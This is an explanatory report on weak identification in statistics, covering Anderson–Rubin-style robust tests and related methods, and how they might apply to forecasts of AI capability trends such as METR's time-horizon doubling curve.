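# Weak identification in AI capability forecasts: can Anderson–Rubin-style tests show when a trend is poorly determined?

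## What it means for data to pin down a trend

Weak identification is a statistical problem in which very different values of an unknown quantity fit the data almost equally well, and the usual margins of error fail to show this. Econometricians have worked on it since the late 1980s, and their oldest remedy is a test that the statisticians Theodore Anderson and Herman Rubin published in 1949. People who forecast AI progress may have the same problem, since many of them fit a curve to a few dozen AI models or fewer and extend it years ahead.

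The best-known curve of this kind comes from METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley. For each AI model, METR estimates a time horizon, which is the length of software task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On a logarithmic scale, the horizons lie close to a straight line against release date, which means steady doubling. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's data up to GPT-5.2, puts the doubling time at 4.3 months, with a 95% range of 3.7 to 5.1. That estimate is fairly precise, but the reanalysis also fits a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve with a ceiling to the same points. All four shapes match the past about equally well, yet their forecasts differ widely. The straight line reaches tasks that take a person 125 years by July 2032 on average, and the quadratic by December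 2029, while the S-curve almost never reaches them. A commenter from METR objected that records going back to 2019 would separate the shapes better, but the four still scored about the same when the author refitted them to the longer record.

Uncertainty about a trend's curvature matters more the further the trend is extrapolated. Suppose AI models arrive evenly over three years, with the same scatter around a quadratic trend throughout. At the end of the three years, uncertainty about the slope and uncertainty about the curvature add similar amounts to the error of the fitted curve. Three years later, the second adds between five and six times as much as the first. METR (2026) made a related point about the AI Futures timelines model, a prominent forecast. The model's results depend heavily on how superexponential future growth will be (how fast the doubling time itself shrinks), and there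 is little data on that.

The trend may well be steepening by now. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used the company's internal data and found that its AI models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the interval for this estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully reproduce the estimate. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also found acceleration on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. It found none on a fourth, but it had only about a year of data on that measure from before reasoning models arrived, so it had little chance of detecting a change.

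### Estimates, standard errors and coverage

METR's straight line is the equation log₂ *h* = *a* + *bt* + *e*, where *h* is an AI model's time horizon, *t* is its release date in years, and *e* is whatever the line doesn't explain. Statisticians would call this equation a model, but this report calls it a "specification" to avoid confusion with systems such as Claude or GPT. The parameters *a* and *b* are fixed but unknown. An estimate is an approximate value for a parameter, computed from data. The parameter *b* is the number of doublings per year, so a doubling time of 4.3 months corresponds to a *b* of about 2.8.

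A different batch of tasks would have given a slightly different estimate. The standard error measures how much the estimate would vary across such repeated samples, and the Wald interval is the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors. A confidence set is more general. It contains all the parameter values that some procedure classifies as compatible with the data, so it need not be an interval around the estimate and can consist of two separate pieces or extend to infinity. Its coverage is the share of repeated samples in which it contains the true value, which should be 95% for a 95% confidence set.

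What an interval measures depends on what counts as a repetition. METR computes its intervals by randomly resampling task families, tasks and runs from those it has (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The intervals therefore describe how the results might have differed with other tasks, but not how they might have differed if companies had released other AI models, which also matters for a trend across models.

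The range of 3.7 to 5.1 months is a Bayesian credible interval. To compute one, the analyst starts from a prior (a distribution of plausible values chosen before looking at the data) and updates it with the data. Such intervals carry no general guarantee of coverage. When the data hold no information about a parameter, updating leaves the prior unchanged. This happened in the reanalysis of METR's data with a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from the prior.

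### Not identified, weakly identified, or only imprecise

Before asking how precise an estimate is, one can ask whether unlimited data of the same kind would single out one value of the parameter. If not, the parameter is not identified. For example, knowing a rectangle's area exactly does not determine its width. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives an example from AI forecasting. It models an AI model's log-odds of success on a task as *α* − *βf*(log₂ *t*), where *t* is now the human time for the task and *f* is a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty. Doubling *f* and halving *β* leaves every predicted success rate unchanged. No number of test runs could distinguish the two versions, so Nguyen and Fithian fixed the end points of *f* by convention. The lack of identification is harmless here because the time horizons do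 not depend on that choice.

A ceiling on growth illustrates weak identification. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) models METR's horizons with the S-curve *h* = *γσ*(*δ*₁*d* + *δ*₂), where *d* is the release date, *γ* is the ceiling, and *σ*(*x*) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ) rises from 0 to 1. Far below the ceiling, *σ*(*x*) is almost exactly eˣ, so the curve is almost exactly exponential, and *γ* matters only through its product with e to the power *δ*₂. Doubling *γ* and lowering *δ*₂ to compensate therefore hardly changes the curve over the dates for which there are data. The S-curve's shortfall from a pure exponential equals the fraction of the ceiling already reached, so it is 10% for an AI model at a tenth of the ceiling and 1% for one at a hundredth. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. With that much noise, a 1% shortfall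 is too small to detect, and a 10% shortfall is only slightly easier to see. Enough data would eventually reveal the shortfall, so the ceiling is identified in principle.

Software that fits such a curve will still report a standard error for *γ*. The calculation uses how quickly the fit worsens close to the best estimate and assumes it keeps worsening in the same way further out. This assumption fails for a ceiling, because beyond some point, raising *γ* another tenfold barely worsens the fit. The Wald interval nevertheless ends at a finite value. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a version of this problem as a reason for not fitting S-curves: with data from only the left side of the curve, small differences in the data can lead to "wildly different asymptotes". The S-curve paper, from February 2026, placed recent AI models on the nearly straight middle part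 of the curve, around the point where growth starts to slow. The acceleration that METR found later in the year counts against that reading.

A parameter can also be strongly identified but imprecise. METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023, based on at most 14 AI models, with an interval from 107 to 161 days. The interval is wide, but the slope is many standard errors from zero, and more data would narrow the interval in the usual way.

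A bend in the trend can be weakly identified or merely imprecise, depending on how the model is written. In the quadratic log₂ *h* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*², the curvature *c* enters linearly, like the slope. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the ordinary confidence interval for *c* keeps its coverage however wide it gets, so *c* is imprecise but not weakly identified. A ceiling, the exponent of a power law or a date of takeoff to infinity enters non-linearly. The ordinary interval for such a parameter can fall far short of its stated coverage, because the same lack of information that widens the interval for *c* can leave this one deceptively narrow.

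### Instruments and moment conditions

Economists encountered weak identification mainly through instruments. Comparing the wages of people with more and less schooling doesn't show how much an extra year of schooling raises wages, because these people also differ in things like ambition and family money. In 1995 the economist David Card used whether young men had lived near a college. Living nearby makes college cheaper, which affects how much schooling people get. It is an instrument if it affects wages only through schooling, which is debatable because places with colleges may also have better jobs. *A statistician's guide to weak-instrument-robust inference in instrumental variables regression* (Londschien, 2025) analyzes Card's data on 3,010 men and adjusts for region and family background to address concerns like this.

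In the equation *y* = *βx* + error, *y* is the logarithm of a man's wage and *x* is his years of schooling. A third variable, the instrument *z*, is his closeness to a college. All three are measured from their averages. If *z* is unrelated to the error, the average of *z*(*y* − *βx*) is zero at the true *β*, which is called a moment condition. Solving it in the sample gives an estimate of *β* equal to the sum of *zy* divided by the sum of *zx*. With a yes-or-no instrument, this is the wage gap between men near and far from a college, divided by the schooling gap between them. For example, a hypothetical wage gap of 4% and a schooling gap of 0.4 years would give a return of 10% per year. But if living near a college barely changed schooling, *z* would be a weak instrument, because the divisor would be close to zero and chance alone could make the estimate enormous or flip its sign. When there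 are more moment conditions than parameters, economists often use the generalized method of moments (GMM), which picks the value that brings all the sample averages as close to zero as possible.

The Anderson–Rubin (AR) test avoids the division by taking a proposed *β*, computing the errors it implies, and checking whether they are unrelated to the instrument. Test inversion collects every value that the test does not reject into a confidence set. *Weak Instrumental Variables* (2021) points out that the test never assumes that the instrument matters, so in large samples the set keeps 95% coverage whether the instrument is strong or weak. *Uniform Validity of the Subset Anderson-Rubin Test under Heteroskedasticity and Nonlinearity* (2025) credits two 1997 papers, one by Dufour and one by Staiger and Stock, with first noticing that this property was useful, nearly half a century after the test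 was introduced.

A fitted trend also has moment conditions, and they don't require an outside instrument. Least squares chooses *a* and *b* so that the errors average zero and are uncorrelated with release date, which makes release date its own instrument. Fitting an S-curve by least squares adds a condition for the ceiling, but that condition carries very little separate information while every AI model is far below the ceiling.

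### What the forecasters measure

METR's current suite has 228 tasks. For most of them, METR paid professionals to try the task and took the geometric mean of the successful times. Nguyen and Fithian report that for 29% it had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's figure. For each AI model, METR then fits a curve of success against the logarithm of human time. The model's horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI model works, and every point on METR's chart is the output of a fitted specification. METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the capabilities that bear on AI research as getting harder to measure.

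The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) places AI models on a single scale by pooling their scores on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Its statistics are similar to those used for time horizons, except that Epoch AI does not tie the scale to an outside unit such as human time. This lets the index combine very different benchmarks, but it also means that a ten-point gap has no plain meaning.

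A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates an AI model's loss (its prediction error) or score to its size, training data or training compute (the amount of calculation used in training). In a common form, loss falls towards a floor as a power of model size. The floor, like the ceiling of an S-curve, is outside the range of the observed data.

Forecasters mostly use these measures as proxies for what they care about, such as the ability to automate AI research. METR cautions that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs. METR's tasks are self-contained, come mostly from software, and have success criteria that a program can check. Adding more tasks of the same kind would make the horizon estimate more precise, but it would not show how the horizon relates to messier work.

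### Two questions about the test

The AR test's usefulness here depends partly on whether its coverage guarantee still holds, which is not obvious. The test needs moment conditions that hold at the true parameter value and a good estimate of how much their sample averages vary. Card had data on thousands of men, while METR re-estimated 14 AI models for its latest task suite. Those 14 observations are also hardly independent, because all the models were scored on the same tasks and companies often build a new model on an earlier one.

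The other, practical question is whether a robust confidence set for a forecast that now looks fragile would have been wide enough to warn readers at the time. It might not have been, because the test takes the forecaster's choice of curve and proxy as given. If the curve is wrong or the proxy is poor, the set can be narrow and wrong.

No one appears to have published an AR test, or any other test robust to weak identification, of a trend in AI capabilities. Work on the test comes from econometrics, statistics and genetics. For example, *Weak-Instrument Inference and Model Diagnostics in Double Machine Learning* (2026) extends it to clustered observations in studies of causal effects. Researchers checking AI trends have used other methods, such as Bayesian refits and resampling. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human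 times through METR's analysis and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons were less stable. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at RAND (2026) recommended bringing econometricians into AI forecasting, which they think draws on too narrow a set of methods. For now, anyone who wants to apply the theory of weak identification to AI trends has to combine separate work on each.

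## How the Anderson–Rubin test works and why it survives weak instruments

Using an instrument such as Card's adds a first stage, *x* = *πz* + *v*, to the outcome equation, *y* = *βx* + *ε*. The first stage links schooling to living near a college, and its coefficient *π* measures the instrument's strength. The errors *ε* and *v* are probably correlated because influences such as ambition affect both, but the instrument must be unrelated to both. Every variable is again a deviation from its average. To adjust for controls such as region, an analyst first subtracts from each variable the part that the controls predict.

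Substituting the first stage into the outcome equation gives the reduced form, *y* = *δz* + *u*, where *δ* = *πβ* and *u* = *ε* + *βv*. Ordinary regressions on *z* estimate *δ* and *π* without trouble. The parameter of interest is their ratio, *β* = *δ*/*π*. With one instrument, two-stage least squares, the standard method, estimates it as *δ̂*/*π̂*, where a hat marks an estimate.

### Why the ratio misbehaves

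In large samples *δ̂* and *π̂* are both close to normally distributed, but their ratio need not be. The usual standard error comes from approximating the ratio with a straight line around the estimates, which works well only if *π̂* rarely comes near zero, where the ratio curves sharply. If *π* is 0.15 and the standard error of *π̂* is 0.10, *π̂* lands within 0.05 of zero in about one sample in seven. It falls below zero in about one in fifteen, which usually gives the estimate of *β* the wrong sign. With a standard error of 0.01, neither would happen in practice.

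Instrument strength therefore depends on the size of *π* relative to its standard error. Traditional large-sample theory obscures this because it holds *π* fixed as the sample grows, so any instrument with a nonzero *π* eventually becomes strong. *Instrumental Variables Regression with Weak Instruments* (Staiger and Stock, 1997) instead lets *π* shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the sample size. The standard error shrinks at the same rate, so the first-stage F statistic (with one instrument, the square of *π̂* divided by its standard error) stays moderate however large *n* becomes. This assumption better approximates how estimators and tests behave in a sample of a given size when the instrument is weak. It is not a claim that instruments actually weaken as data accumulate.

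Under these assumptions, the estimate does not converge to *β* as the sample grows. With one instrument, its distribution approaches that of a ratio of two normal variables, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. The t statistic isn't normal either. Its distribution depends on the correlation between the errors and on the strength of the instrument, and Staiger and Stock showed that the strength can't be estimated precisely even from a very large sample. We therefore can't fix the t test simply by replacing 1.96 with a better multiplier.

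Resampling the data (the bootstrap) does not solve the problem. Andrews, Stock and Sun explain in *Weak Instruments in IV Regression* that the bootstrap simulates new samples from the estimated equations, where *π̂* is practically never exactly zero. *β* is therefore always identified in the simulated samples, even if it isn't in the real data. Resampling, which METR uses, is fine for the slope of a well-determined trend, but it would not make an interval reliable for a weakly identified parameter such as a distant ceiling.

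### Testing a value instead of estimating one

The AR test examines the errors implied by a proposed value *β*₀. Substituting the two equations gives

*y* − *β*₀*x* = *π*(*β* − *β*₀)*z* + [*ε* + (*β* − *β*₀)*v*].

An ordinary regression of the implied errors on *z* therefore estimates the coefficient *π*(*β* − *β*₀). If the proposed value is the true one, this coefficient is zero, whether *π* is large, tiny or itself zero. The test checks whether the estimated coefficient is further from zero than chance would explain. With one instrument, that estimate equals *δ̂* − *β*₀*π̂*, and the statistic is its square divided by its variance:

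AR(*β*₀) = (*δ̂* − *β*₀*π̂*)² / (*s*²<sub>δ</sub> − 2*β*₀*s*<sub>δπ</sub> + *β*₀²*s*²<sub>π</sub>).

Here *s*<sub>δ</sub> and *s*<sub>π</sub> are the standard errors of the two estimates, and *s*<sub>δπ</sub> is their covariance. The formula does not divide by *π̂*. Its numerator is the square of a weighted sum of two nearly normal quantities, and that sum is also nearly normal. At the true value, the statistic therefore exceeds 3.84 in about 5% of samples, regardless of the instrument's strength.

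With *k* instruments, the statistic compares the variation in the implied errors that the instruments predict with the variation that they don't. Multiplied by *k*, it approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with *k* degrees of freedom. If the errors are independent and normal with equal variance, an F distribution gives the exact cutoff in a sample of any size. With 14 observations, an intercept and one instrument, that cutoff is 4.75, rather than the chi-squared cutoff of 3.84. The AR test removes only the error that comes from dividing by a noisy number. Without normal errors, it still needs nearly normal regression estimates and a good estimate of their variance, as the Wald interval does. Andrews and colleagues warn that the theory becomes less reliable where either is missing.

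Instrument strength does affect the test's power, its ability to reject false values. When *β*₀ is wrong, the regression coefficient is *π*(*β* − *β*₀), which is hard to tell from zero if *π* is small. If *π* is exactly zero, the data hold no information about *β*, and the test rejects each value, true or false, in 5% of samples, as a 5% test should.

### A worked example

Suppose an instrument raises the outcome by an estimated 0.30 and the treatment by an estimated 0.15, each with a standard error of 0.10, and the two estimates are uncorrelated. The estimate of *β* is 0.30/0.15, or 2. Its usual standard error is √(0.10² + 2² × 0.10²)/0.15, or 1.49, so the Wald interval runs from −0.92 to 4.92.

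The AR set contains every *β*₀ that satisfies AR(*β*₀) ≤ 3.84, which is a quadratic inequality in *β*₀. The statistic is 0 at *β*₀ = 2 and 9 at *β*₀ = 0, so the test rejects zero. It is 1.4 at 10 and 3.2 at −10, so both values stay in the set. Solving the quadratic shows that the test rejects only the values between −6.18 and 0.52.

This odd-looking set follows from the data. The estimated effect on the outcome is three standard errors from zero, so *β* is unlikely to be zero. The estimated effect on the treatment is only one and a half standard errors from zero, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.35. The true effect on the treatment could therefore be slightly positive or slightly negative, and dividing 0.30 by a number that close to zero gives a very large result of either sign. The Wald interval wrongly includes zero and excludes 50. Someone who knew on other grounds that *β* was positive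 could drop the negative part of the set and conclude that *β* is more than 0.52, with no upper limit.

| Effect on outcome | Effect on treatment | Both standard errors | Wald interval | AR set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 1.71 to 2.29 | 1.74 to 2.33 |
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | −0.92 to 4.92 | below −6.18 or above 0.52 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | −0.90 to 2.24 | every number |

With standard errors of 0.01, the two methods give nearly the same result. The AR set is slightly further to the right because underestimating the denominator raises the ratio more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

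### What the shape of the set reveals

As *β*₀ goes to plus or minus infinity, the one-instrument AR statistic approaches the first-stage F statistic, which is 2.25 in the middle row of the table. The confidence set is therefore a bounded interval exactly when the first stage is significant at the matching level. Otherwise, it is either two rays, as in the middle row, or the whole line, as in the bottom row. It is the whole line when the test rejects no value of *β*₀. With uncorrelated estimates, this happens when the squared t statistics of the two effects add up to less than 3.84.

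According to Londschien's general rule for several treatments, the AR set for a single coefficient is bounded exactly when the Cragg–Donald test, a multivariate version of the first-stage F test, rejects at the same level. He applies it to Card's data with five instruments and three treatments (schooling, work experience and experience squared). The 95% AR set for schooling runs from 0.083 to 0.352 in log wage per year, against 0.058 to 0.232 for the Wald interval from two-stage least squares. The AR set stays bounded up to a confidence level of about 99.86% and is unbounded above that.

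Software can misreport the shape of an AR set. Analysts commonly find the set by testing a grid of values, but the grid covers a limited range and can miss a narrow piece of the set between its points. Moreira and Schlemper (2026), in *Confidence Sets under Weak Identification*, compared grid searches with exact solutions in 158 specifications from five well-known economic applications. In more than 40% of them, a standard command in the statistics package Stata could misreport whether the set was bounded. Exact solutions are available because the AR statistic is a ratio of polynomials in *β*₀, so the set's end points are roots of a polynomial.

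An AR set can also be empty if there are more instruments than treatments. With one instrument for one treatment, it always contains the estimate itself, where the statistic is zero. Suppose two independent instruments each raise the treatment by 0.15, but one raises the outcome by 0.30 and the other by 0.15. They imply effects of 2 and 1. With standard errors of 0.01, no single *β* comes close to fitting both, and the summed statistic is never below about 33, far above the cutoff of 5.99. With standard errors of 0.10, its minimum is 0.33, so noise could easily explain the disagreement, and the set is a pair of rays.

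If the specification is right, the 95% confidence set excludes the true value in only 5% of samples, so it can be empty in at most 5% of them. Dufour (1997), in *Some Impossibility Theorems in Econometrics with Applications to Structural and Dynamic Models*, therefore reads an empty set as a rejection of the specification. The specification may be wrong because one of the instruments affects the outcome directly, or because the treatment does not have one constant, linear effect.

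Short AR sets are harder to interpret than empty ones. The AR statistic at any value is how much worse that value fits than the best-fitting value, plus how badly the best-fitting value itself fits. A moderate conflict between instruments raises the second part at every value, which pushes more values over the cutoff, so the set shrinks and looks precise. In Card's data the conflict is not significant (*p* = 0.12), but it is large enough to make the AR set the shortest of the robust sets that Londschien computes. As the confidence level falls to about 76.8%, the set narrows to a tiny interval near 0.172 and then becomes empty.

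Moreira and Schlemper found more extreme cases when they reanalyzed Motohiro Yogo's 2004 study, which used four instruments to measure how consumption growth responds to interest rates in eleven countries. For the United Kingdom, the AR interval is 0.19 to 0.28, while the conventional one is −0.07 to 0.40. For the United States, the AR set is empty, while the conventional interval is an unremarkable −0.09 to 0.20. The UK interval is probably narrow partly because the instruments conflict, but a reader could not tell this from its end points alone, so it is sensible to report the smallest value of the statistic alongside the set.

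The AR test is robust to weak instruments but not to invalid ones. If every instrument directly affects the outcome in the same direction, they can all imply the same wrong value of *β* and produce a narrow interval around it. *Profiled Anderson–Rubin Test* (2026) deals with this by letting the analyst specify a range for the direct effects, which has to come from outside the data. A value of *β* then stays in the confidence set if it passes the AR test for at least one direct effect in that range. In the top row of the table, allowing a direct effect on the outcome of up to 0.05 in either direction would widen the set from 1.74–2.33 to 1.44–2.71.

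### Why valid sets must sometimes be infinite

The Anderson–Rubin test must sometimes give infinite confidence sets, because no method that always gives a finite set can have valid coverage when instruments may be weak. Gleser and Hwang (1987), in *The Nonexistence of 100(1-α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter*, proved that no confidence interval has both positive confidence and finite expected length in regressions whose explanatory variable contains measurement error, and in some related problems. Dufour extended the result to a much wider class of problems, including instrumental variables.

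When *π* is zero, the instrument holds no information about *β*, and a *β* of two million can produce exactly the same distribution of data as a *β* of two. Now suppose *β* is two million and *π* is not zero, but so close to zero that the samples look almost exactly like samples generated with *π* = 0. A valid 95% set must contain two million in at least 95% of these samples, so it must also contain two million in at least 95% of samples generated with *π* = 0. The same reasoning applies to every other number, so when *π* is zero, the set must contain any given number, however large, with a probability of at least 95%. This is possible only if the set is unbounded in at least 95% of samples.

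This also applies to strong instruments. With normal errors, any kind of sample that can occur when *π* is zero can also occur, very rarely, when *π* is large. A valid confidence set therefore has some chance of being infinite whatever the true parameters are.

So a method that always returns a finite interval must have coverage arbitrarily close to zero for some parameter values. This applies to the Wald interval, and Dufour shows that it also applies to corrected standard errors, higher-order expansions and the bootstrap if their intervals are always finite. His phrase "zero coverage probability" describes the worst case over all possible values of *π*, including values next to zero, not the coverage in a typical study. When *π* is fifteen standard errors from zero, as in the top row of the table, the Wald interval works well. To avoid the result, the analyst would have to rule out a whole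 neighborhood of zero in advance, not just assume that *π* is not zero.

The argument also applies without instruments, whenever the data provide no information about the quantity of interest near some possible parameter value. One of Dufour's other examples is the long-run effect of a permanent change in a system where a fraction *λ* of each period's level carries over to the next. The long-run effect is the immediate effect divided by 1 − *λ*, so it becomes undetermined as *λ* approaches one. He also covers quantities limited to a fixed range, such as a share between 0 and 1. Where the data are uninformative, a valid 95% confidence set for such a quantity must span the entire range in at least 90% of samples.

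The 95% coverage of a robust set is calculated over all samples, including those that give infinite sets. An analyst who reports the set only when it is finite can therefore no longer claim 95% coverage for the reported sets. Tsao (1998) found that, under some conditions, the minimum coverage among samples that give finite sets is zero.

### Beyond linear equations: the S statistic

GMM also covers non-linear specifications with several parameters, collectively *θ*. As Stock, Wright and Yogo note in *A Survey of Weak Instruments and Weak Identification*, weak identification makes the usual GMM statistics non-normal even in large samples. In 2000, James Stock and Jonathan Wright extended the AR idea to this setting with what they called the S statistic:

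S(*θ*₀) = *n* *ḡ*(*θ*₀)′ Ω̂(*θ*₀)⁻¹ *ḡ*(*θ*₀).

Here *ḡ*(*θ*₀) is the list of sample averages of the moments at the proposed value *θ*₀. The matrix Ω̂(*θ*₀) estimates how much these averages vary and co-vary by chance. Dividing by it puts them on a common scale and accounts for the correlation between them. With *d* conditions, the test rejects *θ*₀ when S exceeds the chi-squared cutoff for *d* degrees of freedom. In the linear case with one instrument, the only moment is the average of *z*(*y* − *β*₀*x*), and S is the AR statistic, apart from details of how the variance is estimated.

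The S test, like the AR test, does not require an estimate of *θ* or assume that the averages respond strongly when *θ* changes. It also computes Ω̂ at the proposed value of *θ*, whereas ordinary two-step GMM computes it at a preliminary estimate, which could be very far from the true value under weak identification.

### Gaining power with several instruments: K and conditional likelihood ratio tests

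The AR and S tests are robust to weak instruments, but they lose power when there are more moment conditions than parameters. The 95% cutoff is 3.84 for one condition, 9.49 for four and 18.31 for ten. An analyst who adds nine useless instruments to one good one therefore needs a statistic almost five times as large to reject the same false value. Econometricians have found two main ways to recover the lost power.

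Frank Kleibergen's K test, also called the Lagrange multiplier test, combines the instruments into one per treatment, weighting each by how well it predicts the treatment. With one treatment, the cutoff is then 3.84 however many instruments there are. The errors in ordinary first-stage estimates are correlated with the errors in the outcome equation, so using those estimates as weights would distort the test when instruments are weak. Kleibergen therefore removes the part of the weights that is correlated with the implied errors at *β*₀. If *β*₀ is true, the remaining part is independent of those errors in large samples, so the 3.84 cutoff holds however strong or weak the instruments are.

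The K set can include some of the least plausible values of *β*₀. The K statistic is built from the slope of the AR statistic as *β*₀ varies, and that slope is zero both at the bottom of the curve, where the fit is best, and at the top, where it is worst. For schooling in Card's data, Londschien's K set has two pieces, one from 0.061 to 0.467 and one from −0.594 to −0.059. The second would mean that schooling lowers wages, which the AR test rejects.

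Marcelo Moreira's conditional likelihood ratio test uses *k* times the difference between the AR statistic at *β*₀ and its minimum over all values of *β*. This measures only how much worse *β*₀ fits than the best value. With strong instruments and one treatment, the scaled difference follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. With very weak instruments, its distribution is closer to a chi-squared with *k* degrees of freedom. No fixed cutoff suits both situations, so the test measures instrument strength at *β*₀ and sets its cutoff conditional on that measure. It behaves like an ordinary likelihood ratio test when identification is strong and like the AR test when identification is very weak. *Inference with Weak Instruments* compares the power of the AR, K and conditional tests, and finds that the conditional test reaches the theoretical maximum for tests that satisfy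 a natural symmetry requirement.

The K and conditional likelihood ratio tests can give very different intervals in practice. For Canada in Yogo's study, Moreira and Schlemper obtain a K interval from −0.85 to 250.88 and a conditional likelihood ratio interval from −0.80 to 0.07. They consider conditional tests attractive when there are several instruments, but they don't recommend one test for all purposes. Andrews and colleagues likewise see no consensus on which test to use in that case. The conditional test cannot reveal a badly fitting specification through an empty confidence set, because its statistic is zero at the best-fitting value and the set therefore always contains that value.

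With one instrument and one treatment, the three tests coincide. Andrews and colleagues recommend reporting the AR interval in that case whatever the first-stage F statistic, since nothing is lost when the instrument is strong. The tests also coincide whenever there are exactly as many moment conditions as parameters. Least squares supplies one condition per parameter of a fitted curve, so K and conditional tests offer no gain over S for testing all the parameters of a trend together. Testing one parameter when the others are also unknown is harder.

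### One parameter among several

The AR and S tests assess values for all the parameters jointly. An analyst who cares about only one parameter, *β*, can use projection, which keeps a value of *β* if it passes the joint test with at least one combination of values for the other parameters. Dufour and Taamouti (2005), in *Projection-Based Statistical Inference in Linear Structural Models with Possibly Weak Instruments*, worked this out for linear equations. Projection is valid whenever the joint test is, because if the true values of all the parameters pass the joint test, projection keeps the true *β*. It is also conservative, because the cutoff allows for uncertainty about every parameter, so the true coverage for a single one usually exceeds 95%.

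The subset AR test also chooses the untested parameters, *γ*, to minimize the statistic, but it uses a lower cutoff. Fitting *γ* uses one degree of freedom per parameter, so with *k* instruments and *m* untested parameters the cutoff comes from a chi-squared distribution with *k* − *m* degrees of freedom. This is standard when the data determine *γ* well. In 2012 Guggenberger, Kleibergen, Mavroeidis and Chen proved that the cutoff remains valid when they don't, for linear equations with errors of constant variance. If *γ* is weakly identified, the minimized statistic tends to be smaller than it would be under that chi-squared distribution, so the test rejects the true value less than 5% of the time.

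Londschien compares the subset test with projection for schooling in Card's data. With five instruments and two untested parameters, the subset test has three degrees of freedom and projection has five. At the 99.5% level, the subset test gives a bounded interval from 0.028 to 0.932, while projection gives all values below −1.822 or above −0.023, including zero.

The subset test is conservative under weak identification, so it can use a lower cutoff, and in 2019 Guggenberger, Kleibergen and Mavroeidis showed how to choose one from the data. Their method calculates the *m* + 1 eigenvalues of a matrix. The smallest is the test statistic, and the others reflect how well the instruments determine different combinations of the untested parameters. They based the cutoff on the largest eigenvalue, which belongs to the best-determined combination. As Hoekstra and Windmeijer point out in *Best Feasible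 Conditional Critical Values for a More Powerful Subvector Anderson-Rubin Test* (2026), this eigenvalue is huge when one combination is well determined, even if another is not. The cutoff then returns to its ordinary chi-squared value although identification is weak.

Hoekstra and Windmeijer use the second-smallest eigenvalue instead, and find that the cutoffs tabulated in 2019 still apply. Their test rejects more false values when there are at least two untested parameters, and the two methods are identical when there is only one. They prove part of the result and check the rest by direct calculation and simulation, for the 10%, 5% and 1% levels and up to 20 degrees of freedom.

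*Extrapolating LATE with Weak IVs* (2025) stresses that the earlier subset tests depend on linear equations and on errors with constant variance, and that a more general alternative from 2016 amounts to conservative projection in the linear case. In 2025, Inoue, Jordà and Kuersteiner removed several of these restrictions in *Uniform Validity of the Subset Anderson-Rubin Test under Heteroskedasticity and Nonlinearity*. Their test minimizes the S statistic over the untested parameters and compares the result with the usual chi-squared cutoff. They prove that it is valid for non-linear moment conditions, errors of unequal variance and dependent observations, even if the data do not identify some of the parameters. The minimization has to use the S statistic itself, with Ω̂ recomputed at each candidate value. Plugging in estimates of *γ* from ordinary GMM or two-stage least squares would invalidate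 the result.

A three-parameter S-curve fitted by least squares has three moment conditions, so a subset test of its ceiling would have one degree of freedom and a cutoff of 3.84. The proof requires, among other conditions, that the true parameters not lie on the edge of the permitted range and that the data not trend over time. A series of growing time horizons violates the second condition, so the cutoff may not be valid for AI trends.

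## What simulations and economic studies show about weak identification

The best-known case of weak instruments comes from a very large dataset. In 1991 the economists Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger used quarter of birth as an instrument to estimate the return to schooling in the United States. The law typically made children start school in the autumn of the calendar year they turned six and stay until they turned sixteen. Children born early in the year therefore started school older and could leave with less schooling. Among men born in the 1930s, those born in the first quarter had about 0.1 years less schooling than the others and earned 1.1% less. But quarter of birth explained only 0.01% to 0.02% of the variation in schooling.

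### Random numbers as instruments

Angrist and Krueger let the effect of quarter of birth differ by year and state of birth, which gave them up to 180 instruments. Bound, Jaeger and Baker (1995), in *Problems with Instrumental Variables Estimation*, reproduced their estimates of the return to schooling for 329,509 men. They then repeated the estimation 500 times for each specification, each time giving every man a randomly generated quarter of birth and rebuilding the instruments. Ordinary regression gives a return of 6.3% per year of schooling.

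| Number of instruments | First-stage F | Estimated return (standard error) | Average with random quarters (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.5 | 14.2% (3.3) | not run |
| 30 | 4.7 | 8.1% (1.6) | 6.2% (3.7) |
| 28, finer age controls | 1.6 | 6.0% (2.9) | 6.1% (3.9) |
| 180 | 2.4 | 8.3% (0.9) | 6.0% (1.5) |
| 178, finer age controls | 1.9 | 8.1% (1.1) | 6.0% (1.5) |

Randomly assigned quarters of birth contain no information about schooling, so they can't be used to estimate the return to schooling. Yet a typical run with 178 random instruments gave an estimate four standard errors from zero. Only the first-stage F statistic, which stayed near 1, showed that something was wrong.

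The estimates are near 6% because the first stage overfits. With many useless instruments, it fits chance variation in schooling, including variation that reflects ambition and family money, so the second stage repeats the bias of ordinary regression. Agreement between the two methods therefore doesn't show that the bias was small.

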